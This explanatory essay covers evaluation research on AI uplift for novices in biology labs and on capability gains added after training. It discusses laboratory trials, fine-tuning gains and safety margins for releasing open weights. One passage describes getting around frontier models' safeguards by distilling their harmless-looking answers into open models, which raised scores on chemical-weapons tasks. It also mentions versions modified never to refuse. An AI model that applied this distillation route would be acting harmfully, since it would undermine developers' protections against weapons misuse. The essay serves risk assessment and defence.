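By early 2025, AI models did very well on written tests of practical biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability would help beginners in a real laboratory.

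The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received no instruction in the tasks but could attempt each one as often as they liked.

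Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

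*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that AI probably didn't have a large effect on the hardest measure, but that there were signs it helped modestly. The data can't support a much stronger conclusion, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' records help explain why high test scores didn't carry over. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps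 because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

Trials of work done at a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting everything they could from the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a person can write a workable procedure with a model's help and still fail to carry it out.

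These results don't show how dangerous a specially trained model would be, because nobody in the laboratory trial fine-tuned anything. Training on the right data might reduce mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology system that makes fewer of them because of its specialised training. They warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which OpenAI set out to measure with gpt-oss. A trial of 77 beginners with AI is also weak evidence about what the most able person in a thousand could do, or a trained biologist who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

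The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps separately. Fine-tuning the model might help with some of the remaining obstacles, but it can't give a beginner manual skill. A developer could measure the effect of fine-tuning directly by running a similar trial with a fine-tuned model on harmless tasks, though this would take months and the model might be out of date by the end.

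### How later efforts build on earlier ones

The best result across actors can't fall as long as somebody keeps the best version. It can rise for years, because people who start late can use what others have already made. For example, Kaunismaa and colleagues downloaded versions of open models that other people had already modified never to refuse, so they didn't have to remove the refusals themselves. The biology start-up in METR's footnote would help later actors in the same way, but its work would be more expensive to produce.

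Fine-tuning methods spread, and so do model weights. Newer AI models can also write better training examples, so someone can elicit more capability from old weights with the same method.

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured this last effect. They trained open models on answers from stronger models that had safeguards against dangerous requests. All the answers looked harmless, so the safeguards didn't block them. The researchers then tested the open models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons and calculated how much of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model the training had closed:

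share of the gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

Before training, the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Training Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed about 39% of that gap, and training it on answers from the newer Claude Opus 4 closed 71% of the same gap. If Llama had started at 50 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 70, those figures would correspond to scores of about 58 and 64 after training.

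The open model's original weights were the same in both cases. An evaluator who had fine-tuned it with the best teacher available at the time could have reported an accurate worst case, but a new release from another company would then have made that estimate too low. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, each newer model the researchers tried was a better teacher than its predecessor. More data also helped, though performance on some tasks levelled off after about 500 examples, while on others it kept improving up to 10,000.

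Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the model worse, so the stronger teacher mattered. The safeguards also had some effect, since openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 51% of the gap, while harmless ones on a similar subject closed 34%. But switching to a newer teacher more than made up for the difference.

These percentages come from the AI grader that missed about half of the planted mistakes. A written answer that scores well may also not work in practice. The researchers compared the trained model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with a danger threshold. The rise from one teacher to the next is better evidence than either figure alone, because the same grader scored both.

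New kinds of training data can have a similar effect on harmless skills. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on worked reasoning scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers scored 53.7. An evaluator who had only ordinary answers to train on would have needed a model almost five times as large to get a similar score.

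### Estimates of how much later work adds

Researchers have tried for several years to estimate how much a model can improve after its original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published methods, including fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and choosing among several answers. For each method, they asked how much more computing power in the original training would have produced the same improvement. If the original training used compute C, and matching the improved model would have taken C′, the gain is C′/C.

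Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Many of these figures are lower bounds, so the range of 5 to 20 that people sometimes quote can understate the gains. Combining methods could increase the gains much more. On mathematics tests, training on cleaned-up mathematical data was equivalent to using more than 67 times the training compute, and adding a vote among many answers raised this to over 2,000 times on two of the tests. However, the vote required at least 64 times as much compute to produce each answer, and gains on one kind of task often don't carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one.

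They also found that fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, which a company could afford, and 0.01% is $5,000, which many individuals could. These amounts exclude labour.

METR took a more direct approach in March 2024, testing agents built on GPT-4 with 195 tasks such as coding, fixing servers and answering questions. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to about 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight actions at each step. These changes added another 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically after its developer has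 trained it well, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

That conclusion is the most reassuring evidence here for evaluators, but it rests on one team's work with a limited set of methods. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, so it couldn't try everything that a person with the weights could. More recent results, such as Wei and colleagues' cheap improvements to a hacking agent, are harder to dismiss as a developer correcting its own unfinished model. Kahana and colleagues found that the best public version of Llama 3.1 8B beat the best popular one by 12.8 points in mathematics but only 3.4 points overall. The gains depend on the skill and on how much effort the developer had already put into it.

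### Margins and forecasts

If later work will probably raise the score, an evaluator can allow for it in advance. METR and Davidson et al. both recommend a safety margin, so that a developer adds protections before the model reaches the level that seems dangerous. With this margin, the developer treats the model as safe only if the evaluator's result plus the largest gain the developer expects from later work is below the danger threshold.

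Choosing g is difficult. With a result of 60 and a threshold of 70, a gain of 8 points, like the one METR achieved, would leave the model at 68, and the developer could release it. A gain of 12.8 points, as in the Llama mathematics result, would take it to 72.8. Neither figure is really right for g. METR and the makers of the Llama versions began with models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task as hard as an evaluator should, so E would already include some of their gains. Points on one test also aren't equivalent to points on another.

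A forecast based on the evaluator's own method would suit the purpose better. The developer could fine-tune the same open model with teacher models from successive years, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, and then extend the trend to future teachers. They suggest that developers of open models test for this kind of improvement before release and allow for progress in the leading models. Such a forecast would account for better data, but not for a new training method or a much better scaffold.

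The developer also has to decide how far ahead to look. In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer recommends forecasting improvements as well as repeating evaluations. Repeated tests shorten the period that each margin has to cover. If later work adds a point a month and the developer tests every six months, it needs a margin of 6 points, plus a little for the time it takes to respond. Without repeated tests, a model that stays in use for 18 months would need a margin of 18. (The steady rate is an assumption, and gains may well slow down.)

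### Acting on a worse result

Repeating an evaluation reduces risk only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters, limit access to vetted customers, close a fine-tuning service or withdraw the model. Every request passes through its servers, so a change takes effect for all users at once. But if someone steals the weights, withdrawing the service doesn't stop the thief from improving the stolen copy.

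After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can delete the official download page, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have or the versions they have made from them. A new licence wouldn't stop someone who intends to commit a crime. The developer's forecast before release therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life.

An open model's useful life may be fairly short, because someone who wants the most dangerous model available has little reason to keep working on an old one when a better one is free. Open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to eight months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), so an open model can fall behind newer open releases quickly. Later improvements to old weights would then matter less, but only because attackers had something better. If developers stopped releasing stronger open weights, the old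 ones would remain the best available and people would have more reason to improve them.

Repeated tests of released weights can still give useful warning. If a new method makes an old model much better at finding software flaws, the developer can tell software makers which kinds to look for and fix. Suppliers of biological materials could tighten their checks on orders. The developer can also hold back its next release. These measures reduce the harm people can do with the model, but they depend on other organisations acting in time.

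A developer can't fully control even a hosted model, because people can keep the answers it has already given. If someone has used those answers to train an open model, withdrawing the hosted one only stops them from collecting more. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies check who their customers are or restrict some scientific abilities to people they have vetted. Companies would have to do either before the answers leave their servers, when they can't easily tell from harmless-looking questions who intends misuse.
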